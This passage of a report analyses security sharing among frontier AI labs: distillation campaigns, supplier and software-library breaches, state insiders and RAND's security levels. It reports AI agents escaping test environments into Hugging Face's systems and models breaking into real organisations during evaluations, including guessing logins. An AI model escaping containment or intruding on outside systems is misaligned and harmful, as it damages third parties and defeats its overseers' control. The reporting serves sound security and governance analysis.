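Companies that share account data can find coordinated accounts that each would miss alone. Suppose a laboratory spreads 900 accounts evenly across three American companies, and each company investigates only when it finds 500 accounts behaving alike. None would investigate its 300, but if the companies compare payment details and internet addresses, they find all 900. They give up little by sharing, because a list of suspicious accounts reveals almost nothing about how a company builds its models.

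Anthropic said in February that it was already passing technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. In April Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. Hindustan Times carried the story as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The story relies mainly on anonymous sources, but OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

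The sources also said that sharing remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. Their caution is understandable because, while a warning about hackers protects everyone's computers, these three large companies were cooperating against competitors that charge less.

### What happened after April

In September 2026 three US government agencies backed the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three laboratories that Anthropic accused. The agencies claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and that the Chinese government probably knows about it.

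Government agencies may have intelligence that companies lack. But some of their evidence may have come from the companies, in which case the agencies aren't confirming the story independently. The dates they give also can't all be right. They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its models R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about seven months after R1. The agencies may have been thinking of later DeepSeek models.

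It is harder to establish how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. The Hindustan Times notes that in April the American companies hadn't shown how much of China's progress depended on it. DeepSeek, the most famous of the accused companies, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported. That figure alone doesn't support a claim that distillation was central to DeepSeek's work, though a small set of well-chosen answers can be valuable, and DeepSeek may have taken far more from other companies.

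Sharing information doesn't seem to have stopped distillation. According to the agencies, Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, two months after Bloomberg's report. On 30 September OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' "protected reasoning", the internal record of how a model works through a task. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July and reports that the operators manipulated the model rather than breaking into a database. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

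The exchange may still have reduced the damage or exposed the later campaigns sooner. Outsiders can't tell, because the companies haven't published how many accounts they found with one another's help or how long finding them took.

There are also gaps in who takes part. The three agencies list xAI's model Grok among the targets, but xAI doesn't belong to the Forum. The agencies recommend that AI companies compare activity with cloud platforms and with the intermediaries that sell access to many models at once. These comparisons would still miss a laboratory that buys records of other people's conversations with a model, because the buyer needs no account. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this route as much harder to stop than direct attacks.

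### Whether distillation is theft

Martindale reports that the Chinese government has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. This warning is a response to possible restrictions, not evidence for or against the accusations.

An accused laboratory could offer the better defence that its engineers used Claude to write ordinary software, as many engineers do. The American agencies themselves say that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for internal development. A reseller might also have mixed the laboratory's requests with those of other customers. These arguments cast more doubt on the size of the campaigns than on their existence, because they don't easily explain why someone would ask the same kind of question tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts.

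Even if every accusation is accurate, "theft" may be the wrong word, because the owner still has its model and the distiller has usually paid somebody for access. Anthropic alleges that the laboratories used fraudulent accounts to break its terms of service and regional restrictions. It also calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate" method, because companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice ends. AI companies are also in an awkward position to complain, since they trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without asking.

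The accusers' best reply is that people who used false names and disguised their traffic probably knew they were breaking the rules. They also argue that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which would make the copying dangerous regardless of its legal status. That second argument is the reason to treat distillation as a matter for a safety consortium. Without it, the companies would mainly be protecting their revenue, and the Forum's exchange would look more like the cartel that Gomez described.

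### Outside attackers and a company's own failures

The distillation case suggests that companies share information more readily when they are victims than when they are at fault. A company that reports an outside attacker may gain sympathy and help, while one that reports a dangerous fault in its own model risks embarrassment, lawsuits and lost customers. Anthropic's report on distillation also supported its long-standing argument for export controls on advanced chips.

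But hardly anyone contributed to AIS, even though it was also built for warnings about outside attackers and removed the sender's name, so a common enemy is evidently not enough to make members share. The three AI companies had other advantages that may matter more. They were few, had expert staff, and could use each other's warnings immediately, and the same laboratories were allegedly copying all of them.

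Companies have also disclosed failures in AI systems. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* summarises the results the two companies published after testing each other's models in 2025. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design biological weapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in tests of whether they make things up, and were more vulnerable than its own to some jailbreaks. Each company had agreed to let a competitor look for faults, although the models were already on the market and each could criticise the other in return. Several companies also disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had escaped from test environments, but in at least one case an outside victim already knew about the incident.

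The evidence can't settle the question, because outsiders see an unrepresentative part of what companies share. A company that catches a foreign rival copying its model has good reasons to publicise it. But if it confidentially warned five competitors about a serious fault in its own safeguards, none of the six would have much reason to make the warning public. The Forum's jailbreak collections may contain many such admissions.

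Even a full count of the reports could mislead. Suppose a company detects 40 distillation campaigns in a year and tells its rivals about 30. It also finds 200 jailbreaks that work on its own models and shares 50. The rivals receive more reports about the company's own weaknesses than about outsiders, even though it shared 75% of the campaigns and only 25% of the jailbreaks.

A fair comparison would therefore need a record of what each member found, how serious each finding was, whether the member sent it, and how long the member waited before sending it. The Forum could collect those figures from all six companies and publish only the totals. A company that wanted to look open could leave awkward findings off its list, so an independent reviewer would also have to check a sample against its internal records.

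## Case reports of leaks and of suppliers shared by rivals

Outsiders can't see what the Frontier Model Forum's members tell one another, but since 2023 companies and journalists have revealed several security failures at AI companies. Most of these began with a supplier or piece of software that several competitors relied on, and none began in a consortium's own channel.

### A break-in that OpenAI kept private

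Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal message board where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest work. According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports*, the hacker took details of how OpenAI designs its technology but didn't reach the systems where it builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff in April 2023 and informed the board. The attack was not publicly disclosed until the New York Times reported it 15 months later (Fortune, 2024).

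Jackson (2024), citing anonymous sources in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, reports that OpenAI's executives made no public announcement because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. According to the same sources, the executives didn't tell law enforcement because they didn't believe the hacker had links to a foreign government.

Both reasons would be weaker today. The Frontier Model Forum didn't exist in April 2023, so OpenAI had no reports from its members to lose. If the message board had contained jailbreak reports from five competitors, those competitors would have needed to know immediately. A company that has just discovered an intruder also often can't tell who the intruder works for. A consortium can avoid relying on that judgement by requiring members to report any break-in to a system that holds shared material. The Forum hasn't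 said whether its agreement requires this.

### Mercor, and the people who used what leaked

Mercor, a three-year-old startup, pays experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce material for training AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). It therefore held information from three competitors at once. In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library of ready-made code that programmers build into their software, and attacked Mercor through it. Mercor confirmed the breach, which may have exposed sensitive data about companies and users.

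A competitor would be most interested in the instructions that came with the work. What a laboratory asks doctors to write, and how it wants their answers graded, may reveal which skills it is trying to give its next model. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the exposed material included training methods as well as personal data. Nobody has shown that any of Mercor's customers obtained another's methods.

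TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026), citing a report in WIRED, says that Meta suspended its work with Mercor. OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and a class action followed on behalf of more than 40,000 people. The suspension protected information that Meta had not yet sent to Mercor, but it couldn't recover anything Mercor already had.

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic gave access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could repair their own systems first. A handful of people in a private chat group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that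 one of them was a contractor to Anthropic or worked for one, and that the group combined that person's access with information from the Mercor breach to guess where the model was.

The group was still using Mythos when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic responded that it was "investigating a report" of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, which suggests it may have first heard of the problem from journalists. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group used the model to build simple websites rather than to attack anyone, and that Bloomberg's source claimed the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic found no evidence of an effect on its core systems.

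Nothing in these reports suggests that the group copied the model's weights. If it didn't, Anthropic could end the leak by closing the account. But a group that wanted to attack someone could have used the same access before then.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. The earlier calculation of circle size supports his general point. If each of 40 companies has a 2% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 55%. But his explanation doesn't fit this case well, because the reported route was a contractor to Anthropic, and the same leak could have happened if Anthropic had admitted only 10 companies.

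The calculation should therefore include suppliers. If a consortium has 12 members and each lets five suppliers handle the shared material, 72 organisations could leak it. If each independently has a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the annual chance of at least one leak is 77%, compared with 22% for the 12 members alone. A member may not know that it has given a supplier access if the material sits in an email system or document store that another company runs.

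Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the result of its investigation. At the end of August, it was still developing security practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, a later model that also runs without the usual safeguards against hacking (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

### Shared code that nobody signed for

OpenAI also had a narrow escape. On 31 March, attackers whom investigators believe to be linked to North Korea tampered with Axios, a widely used open-source library unrelated to the news outlet. One of OpenAI's automated processes for building software downloaded the altered version, and that process had access to a certificate that Macs use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole it could have passed off malicious software as ChatGPT.

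OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably failed to take the certificate. It updated its certificates anyway and required all users of its Mac apps to install new versions, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026) reports.

A company can choose Mercor, negotiate a contract with it and sue it, but open-source libraries usually come with a licence that disclaims liability, and their maintainers have not promised anyone confidentiality. If a consortium asked its members to list their suppliers, they would probably name the companies they pay and leave out open-source libraries such as LiteLLM and Axios. The consortium would also need a list of software components, because one altered component could affect several members on the same day.

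### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where AI developers publish and download models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and got into the platform's production systems, which serve its users. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July and worked with Hugging Face on the response.

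OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check what the models had done in both companies' networks and whether they had affected anyone else. It also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI and the two organisations published their reports on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had still left questions unanswered.

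In the Mercor case, outside criminals attacked a supplier to AI companies, whereas in this case a safety test at OpenAI harmed Hugging Face, a platform that OpenAI's competitors also use. A competitor with models or data on Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests and no contract with OpenAI that covered the damage. Consortium members are exposed to one another in this way even if they never share documents.

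The announcement also did some good. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later, and its findings involved three more Forum members.

### One evaluator and four laboratories

Irregular, a security company based in Tel Aviv, tests how well unreleased AI models can hack. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all used it. In a typical test, the model has to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. Anthropic's models ran without their usual safeguards because the aim was to measure what they could do. From April 2026, some of Irregular's simulated networks were unintentionally connected to the internet, and models from all four companies got into the systems of real organisations.

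Anthropic reviewed 141,006 old test runs and found six in which this had happened, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups the six runs into three incidents and reports that the company told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular informed OpenAI on 29 July. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) covers the disclosures by OpenAI and Meta, and The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* covers Google's.

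| Developer | How it found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Searched its own test records on 23 and 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Irregular told it | 5 August |
| Google | Detected the incidents in July, by its own account | 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report |

The total number of organisations that the models broke into is unclear, because the laboratories' counts may overlap. Anthropic and Google each reported three, and OpenAI and Meta each reported at least one. Irregular had invented a company name for a test without realising that a real website used it, and it ran that test for several customers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that models from different laboratories attacked the same site. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't noticed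 the break-ins.

Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and accepted that either company could have caught the problem by checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the tests. Irregular attributed the clash of names to a human oversight and promised clearer agreement with customers about how each test is set up. It also said it typically completes these evaluations in about 48 to 72 hours, which is very little time to check thousands of simulations.

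Anthropic had spent much of the spring strengthening its security, and at one point moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In August it admitted that this effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Companies tend to guard the systems they own. An evaluator's network becomes dangerous when someone puts a capable model inside it, even if the network looks harmless because it contains nothing secret.

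Suppose each of the four laboratories had its own evaluator, and each evaluator had an independent 5% chance of making this mistake in a given year. The chance that all four would make it in the same year would be one in 160,000. If all four laboratories shared one evaluator, the chance would be 5%. This is the correlated risk from the earlier model of circle size. Irregular's customers may not have known that they shared it, because evaluators don't necessarily tell one client who the others are.

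A shared supplier also makes repairs faster. Once Anthropic had found the fault, Irregular could correct it in one place and warn its other customers. If the four laboratories had used separate evaluators, the other three would have had to search for similar mistakes on their own, and might never have looked. Sharing an evaluator makes laboratories more likely to have the same problem, but also to hear about it.

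The warning reached OpenAI within two days of Irregular receiving it. There is no public sign that it went through the Frontier Model Forum, even though all four laboratories are members. Part of the reason may be that a faulty connection in a supplier's network fits none of the Forum's three published categories, although a member could perhaps have reported the models' break-ins at real companies as a capability finding. Irregular asked for clearer ways to coordinate across organisations, with rules agreed in advance for handing over evidence such as transcripts of what the models did.

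Irregular found no evidence that anyone had broken into a customer's systems or that a customer's data had leaked, so as far as anyone knows, the laboratories didn't lose secrets to one another. But Irregular also reported that most frontier models could easily exploit the real website. No single laboratory could have reported this, because it requires results from several companies' models. An evaluator that tests competitors' unreleased models knows who is ahead, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge could make a race between bitter rivals more dangerous. This is one reason evaluators need strict confidentiality rules.

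Confidentiality also affected what the public could learn. Irregular wrote that it had timed its report to follow "public comments from all relevant customers", but the report was online by mid-August, a month before Google confirmed its incidents. Irregular may have considered Google's incidents separate, or it may have been protecting a client that wasn't ready to speak. Either way, a reader in August would have assumed that every laboratory involved had already come forward. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed the incidents only after the Wall Street Journal's story. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Google had been one of the few AI laboratories without a disclosed security lapse.

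Google had some reason to treat the matter as minor. It told the three affected companies, reported no harm to them, and said that its model had stopped on its own each time. A consortium would still want to hear about such a case quickly, because a competitor that uses the same evaluator needs to check its own tests whether or not anyone was harmed.

Irregular switched off the affected test, began having people review more of what the models do, and set up a team to challenge its own assumptions. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google said it had worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process. Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside organisations. It resumed them after asking every organisation that runs such tests to follow common practices, including no internet access by default and a check of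 the environment before each test.

Anthropic can impose these conditions because it decides who may test its models. If the other three laboratories each write their own conditions, Irregular will have four sets to follow, and differences between them could cause new misunderstandings. The laboratories could agree on one set through the Forum. Safety requirements for an evaluator's network do not involve prices or release dates, so this is the kind of cooperation that Felstead thinks would probably survive an antitrust challenge.

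Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models from several companies, had a similar incident with OpenAI's models in July. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. The incidents at Irregular went unnoticed for up to three months. This suggests that live monitoring can greatly shorten the time between a failure and a warning, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the institute was already on alert after the news about Hugging Face a week earlier.

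### When a rival buys the supplier

A supplier can also pass a company's information to a competitor without a break-in if the competitor buys all or part of the supplier. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which had prepared training data for several of Meta's competitors, and Scale's founder went to work for Meta. The purchase doesn't show that any competitor's information reached Meta, but it does show that an independent supplier can quickly gain a part-owner its customers would not have chosen to trust.

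The inequality q × L > G, introduced at the beginning, helps explain the danger. An independent supplier that leaks one customer's secrets to another risks losing all its other customers, so L, the loss if it gets caught, is large. Once a rival owns the supplier, the rival profits directly from what the supplier knows, so G, the gain from misuse, rises. Some of the other customers will then leave. Leaving protects their future work, but it also reduces the business the supplier has to lose, so L falls and the information they have already shared may become less safe.

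Laboratories that stop using a supplier after a rival buys it may already have left much of their confidential information there. Suppose a laboratory sends a supplier detailed instructions every month for two years, a rival then buys the supplier, and the laboratory stops sending instructions a month later. The new owner has received one month of new instructions, but the previous 24 months of instructions may still be on the supplier's servers. A well-drafted contract would give the laboratory notice of any sale and require the supplier to delete the laboratory's files before the sale closed. The supplier's employees would still remember what they had learned, however, and those who know the most may be the people the rival wanted to hire.

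Buying an evaluator would be more sensitive than buying a data supplier. If one of Irregular's four customers bought it, the buyer could learn how three competitors' unreleased models had performed. A consortium that relies on a private company for testing or for storing incident reports should therefore decide beforehand what happens if someone buys that company. The Open Secure AI Alliance avoids some of this risk by moving to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit with no shares for a rival to buy, but the alliance can still come to depend on a large donor.

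### Why the cases give no leak rate

| Case | What outsiders reached, or nearly reached | Where it happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's message board, 2023 | Details of AI designs | OpenAI's own systems | Press report, 15 months later |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Personal data and possibly training methods | A supplier to at least three rivals | Mercor confirmed it |
| Axios library, March 2026 | A certificate, probably not stolen | OpenAI's systems, through shared code | OpenAI announced it |
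| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | A vendor's environment | Press report |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | The platform's production systems | A platform that rivals share | The companies involved |
| Irregular's tests, from April 2026 | Systems of unrelated organisations | An evaluator for four rivals | Anthropic's review; press report in Google's case |

Five of the six cases involved a supplier or a shared software component, and none involved a consortium's formal channel. But the last two were containment failures rather than leaks of a laboratory's secrets, and the Axios case was a near miss. The remaining three are weak evidence of a pattern, particularly since the Mythos leak resulted partly from the Mercor leak.

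Suppliers are probably a greater leak risk than the consortium itself. They handle their customers' material every working day, while a consortium may pass on a report only occasionally. They also employ contractors whom the customer has never met. If a customer uploads a competitor's jailbreak report to a supplier's systems, the supplier may have no obligation to that competitor.

The published cases can't show how much weaker suppliers are than consortium channels, because they include only leaks that someone detected and then made public. Suppose suppliers and consortium channels each leak ten times in a year. Victims notice 60% of the supplier leaks and publicise 80% of those, since a company that loses personal data often has to tell the people concerned. They notice only 20% of the consortium leaks, because a rival that misuses a report leaves few traces, and publicise 10% of those,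 because neither side wants the attention. The public would then hear of about five of the ten supplier leaks and probably none of the ten consortium leaks. These percentages are invented, but the real ones could easily differ as much between suppliers and consortium channels.

The lack of known leaks from the Frontier Model Forum would be weak evidence that leaks are rare, even if every leak became public. Six members exchanged information for about 18 months up to September 2026, or about nine member-years. If each member had a 2% chance of leaking per year, the chance of no leak in that time would be 83%. At 10% per year, which would be alarming, it would still be 39%.

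The way these cases came to light also suggests there are others. The public learned of the OpenAI break-in, the Mythos leak and the incidents involving Google's model from journalists, and might still not know about them if anonymous sources had kept quiet.

The number of incidents a company finds also depends heavily on how thoroughly it looks. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in July and found three incidents. In September it disclosed a fourth case of a model getting into someone else's systems without permission (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company had scanned about 481 million transcripts by then, and that the same outside partner had built all four tests involved. A consortium that collects incident figures should therefore ask each member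 how many records it searched as well as how many incidents it found, because finding none in 500 records is very weak evidence that none occurred.

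## Case reports and assessments of state actors inside member organisations

Criminals, careless suppliers and badly designed tests caused most of those incidents. But a government that wanted a consortium's reports could set up a company to apply for membership, order an existing member to hand the reports over, or recruit a member's employee. It could also let a well-known company from its own territory join openly. Each case needs a different defence because different people would know about the government's role and different evidence would expose it.

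| Situation | Who inside the member knows | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The member is a front for a government | A few owners or managers | Owners nobody can trace; income that its customers don't explain |
| The member is a real company that obeys a government order | The people who receive the order, perhaps one lawyer and one engineer | The published law shows the power exists; only a court case or a leak shows its use |
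| The member is honest, but an employee works for a government | The employee | A false identity, unexplained money, or access that doesn't fit the job |
| The member comes openly from a rival state | Everyone | Its nationality is public; where it sends the reports is not |

There is no public case of a front company in an AI safety consortium. The best-documented front in the technology business was Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than a hundred countries. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it in 1970 and weakened the machines so they could read customers' messages. Journalists revealed this only in 2020. Crypto AG had real products and real employees, most of whom didn't know about the operation, so it would have passed any check for companies with no real business. Anyone trying to trace its ultimate owners would have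 got no further than a law firm in Liechtenstein. A consortium could refuse applicants whose ownership it can't trace, though this would also exclude some honest private companies.

### What governments can order companies to do

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Outsiders don't know how often Chinese agencies use it. A narrower rule, in force since September 2021, covers information closer to what a safety consortium shares. It requires companies that make network products in China to report security flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days.

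That November an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source library, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it, as the norms of security research call for. In December the ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had been slow to tell the ministry as well. It is unclear whether the rule would cover a jailbreak that works on another company's model, but a Chinese member that received one would have good reason to report it to be safe.

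American members also face government orders. In 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in. US surveillance law has also let agencies direct communications companies, usually in secret, to help collect foreigners' messages. Britain can also issue secret orders to technology companies. In February 2025, after press reports of such an order, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for online backups from British customers.

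A French or Canadian company might therefore hesitate to send details of its unrepaired weaknesses to a consortium that keeps everything on American servers. American and Chinese state powers aren't equivalent, since Apple could fight the FBI in open court and a Chinese company could hardly challenge the Ministry of State Security that way. But a right to appeal gives little protection to a foreign member that never hears about the order.

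Members can promise to tell one another about government demands, but only where the law lets them. Limiting what each member holds is more useful, because a company cannot hand over a report that it never received or has deleted.

### Employees who worked for a government

Saudi Arabia's recruitment of Twitter staff is the clearest case of a state using insiders at a technology company. The Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot* announced charges in November 2019 against Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, who had worked at Twitter, and Ahmed Almutairi, an alleged go-between. Prosecutors alleged that they obtained private user information and passed it to Saudi officials. Alzabarah, an engineer, allegedly looked up more than 6,000 accounts. The main charge in the Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* was acting as an agent of a foreign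 government without notifying the Attorney General, an offence that doesn't depend on whether the information was a trade secret.

A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and the judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced To 42 Months In Federal Prison*. He later appealed. Alzabarah had already left for Saudi Arabia. Both men had ordinary jobs under their own names, so a background check when they joined would probably have found nothing. Twitter might have caught Alzabarah much sooner by comparing his searches with his duties. Saudi Arabia is a partner of the United States, so a company that watched only for agents of hostile states would not have been watching for Saudi agents.

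China has recruited employees as well. Xu Yanjun, an officer of its Ministry of State Security, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to lecture at a Chinese university in 2017, and later asked him for technical documents. By then the company and the FBI were watching. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018, an American jury convicted him in 2021, and he was sentenced to 20 years in prison. To the engineer, the first approach would have looked like an invitation to give a talk with his expenses paid, which AI researchers often receive.

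### Linwei Ding and the difference between a theft and a state

The best-known AI case, that of Linwei Ding, is weaker evidence than it first appeared. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and data centres to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company, Rongshu, and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his identity card to make him appear to be at the office (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*).

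Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 and added charges in February 2025. In January 2026 a jury found him guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day for the thefts (Business Today, *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup*, 2026). The maximum was ten years for each count.

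The timing of the evidence seems to have mattered. Ding applied for a Chinese government talent programme in late 2023 and wrote that he wanted to help China reach an international level of computing power, but he had already finished the uploads. The judge's order concerns what he knew or intended while he was making them. Prosecutors also argued that he meant to help two entities that the Chinese government controls. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* summarises the ruling as finding that the government proved theft but not a link to a state.

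The Ding case doesn't show that China had an agent inside Google. But Google's loss is the same whoever Ding meant to help, and a consortium would want to prevent a similar loss in either case. Espionage cases can also go on for years without a verdict. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped economic espionage charges against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, after 15 years (Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026)). A consortium that waited for a court to confirm a government's role before removing anyone's access might wait many years.

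### North Korean workers under stolen names

North Korea places people in foreign companies on a far larger scale, mainly to collect their wages. A worker abroad applies for a remote job under a stolen American identity. The employer sends a laptop to a paid helper in the United States, who plugs it in at home and installs software that lets the worker control it remotely, so the worker appears to be in the country.

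Two New Jersey men who ran such a scheme used at least 80 stolen identities to place workers at more than 100 American companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. In April 2026 they were sentenced to nine years and nearly eight years in prison. Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) describes an October indictment that covers more than 70 other companies and about $3 million in earnings between 2019 and 2025. This averages about $43,000 per company, less than one engineer's annual salary, so many of the workers probably didn't keep their jobs long.

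In September the FBI searched more than 40 homes and other sites in Texas where helpers allegedly kept such laptops. That month the security firm CrowdStrike was finding an average of two new cases a day, and its head of counter-adversary operations told Volz there were probably many more (*FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*).

Most of these workers wanted a salary, but some stole data, and a few tried to extort their employers. The indictment in the New Jersey case also alleged that someone overseas had opened files, some of them under military export controls, at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The victims in the October indictment were in fields such as health care, retail and manufacturing. None of these announcements names a frontier developer.

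The method still matters to a consortium, because a person who can get hired to write software can also get hired to read jailbreak reports. A video interview is now weak evidence of who is being hired, since the North Koreans pay Americans to appear on camera for them. Asking new staff to collect their laptops in person would be harder to get round. A consortium could require this of anyone who opens shared reports, including a supplier's remote contractors.

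### What the public knows about the AI laboratories

The most serious recent allegation concerns OpenAI, which found a thumb-sized audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company. *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (Times of Israel, 2026) describes how investigators say they traced the recorder to him. The room had no camera, but others nearby had recorded him close to it nearly a dozen times, although he had no authority to use the room. He had also asked a workplace AI tool about meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television.

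Senior officials immediately spoke of a threat to national security. In October, prosecutors told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that a Saudi military official had paid for his wife's flight there (Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* (2026)). A month later, the prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November a judge granted bail and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*).

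Alfozan is charged only with intercepting private conversations and has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say they recovered 540 recordings, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and found trade-secret material on his computer. An OpenAI engineer might have had some of that material for work. Alfozan's trial was due to begin on 20 January 2027, so even the basic allegation had not yet been tested in court.

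The remaining claims about spies at AI laboratories are supported by less evidence. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a republished Wall Street Journal article from October, reports that several Trump administration officials regard Chinese employees at technology companies as a security weakness and allege that some share secrets with Beijing. The article gives no names or evidence. It also quotes a security consultant who believes that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there", but this is a guess, and he has a commercial interest in the claim.

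OpenAI takes the possibility seriously. Its training includes a story about a stranger with a child who befriends an employee at a playground and starts to ask about work. This scenario shows what the company fears, but not how often it happens. Apple and xAI have filed lawsuits over employees who allegedly took confidential files to OpenAI, but those cases involve competitors and no government.

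There seems to be no confirmed case so far of a government agent inside a frontier AI laboratory. Intelligence services have recruited people in social media and aviation, so it would be surprising if they had ignored AI. Any such cases would be either undetected or still under watch by a company and the FBI.

### RAND's five levels of security

A laboratory can prepare for state actors without knowing whether any are already inside it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report by the research institute RAND, sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. It then defines five corresponding security levels, and a system reaches a level if it can probably stop attackers of that class.

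| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 experts, several months, $1 million |
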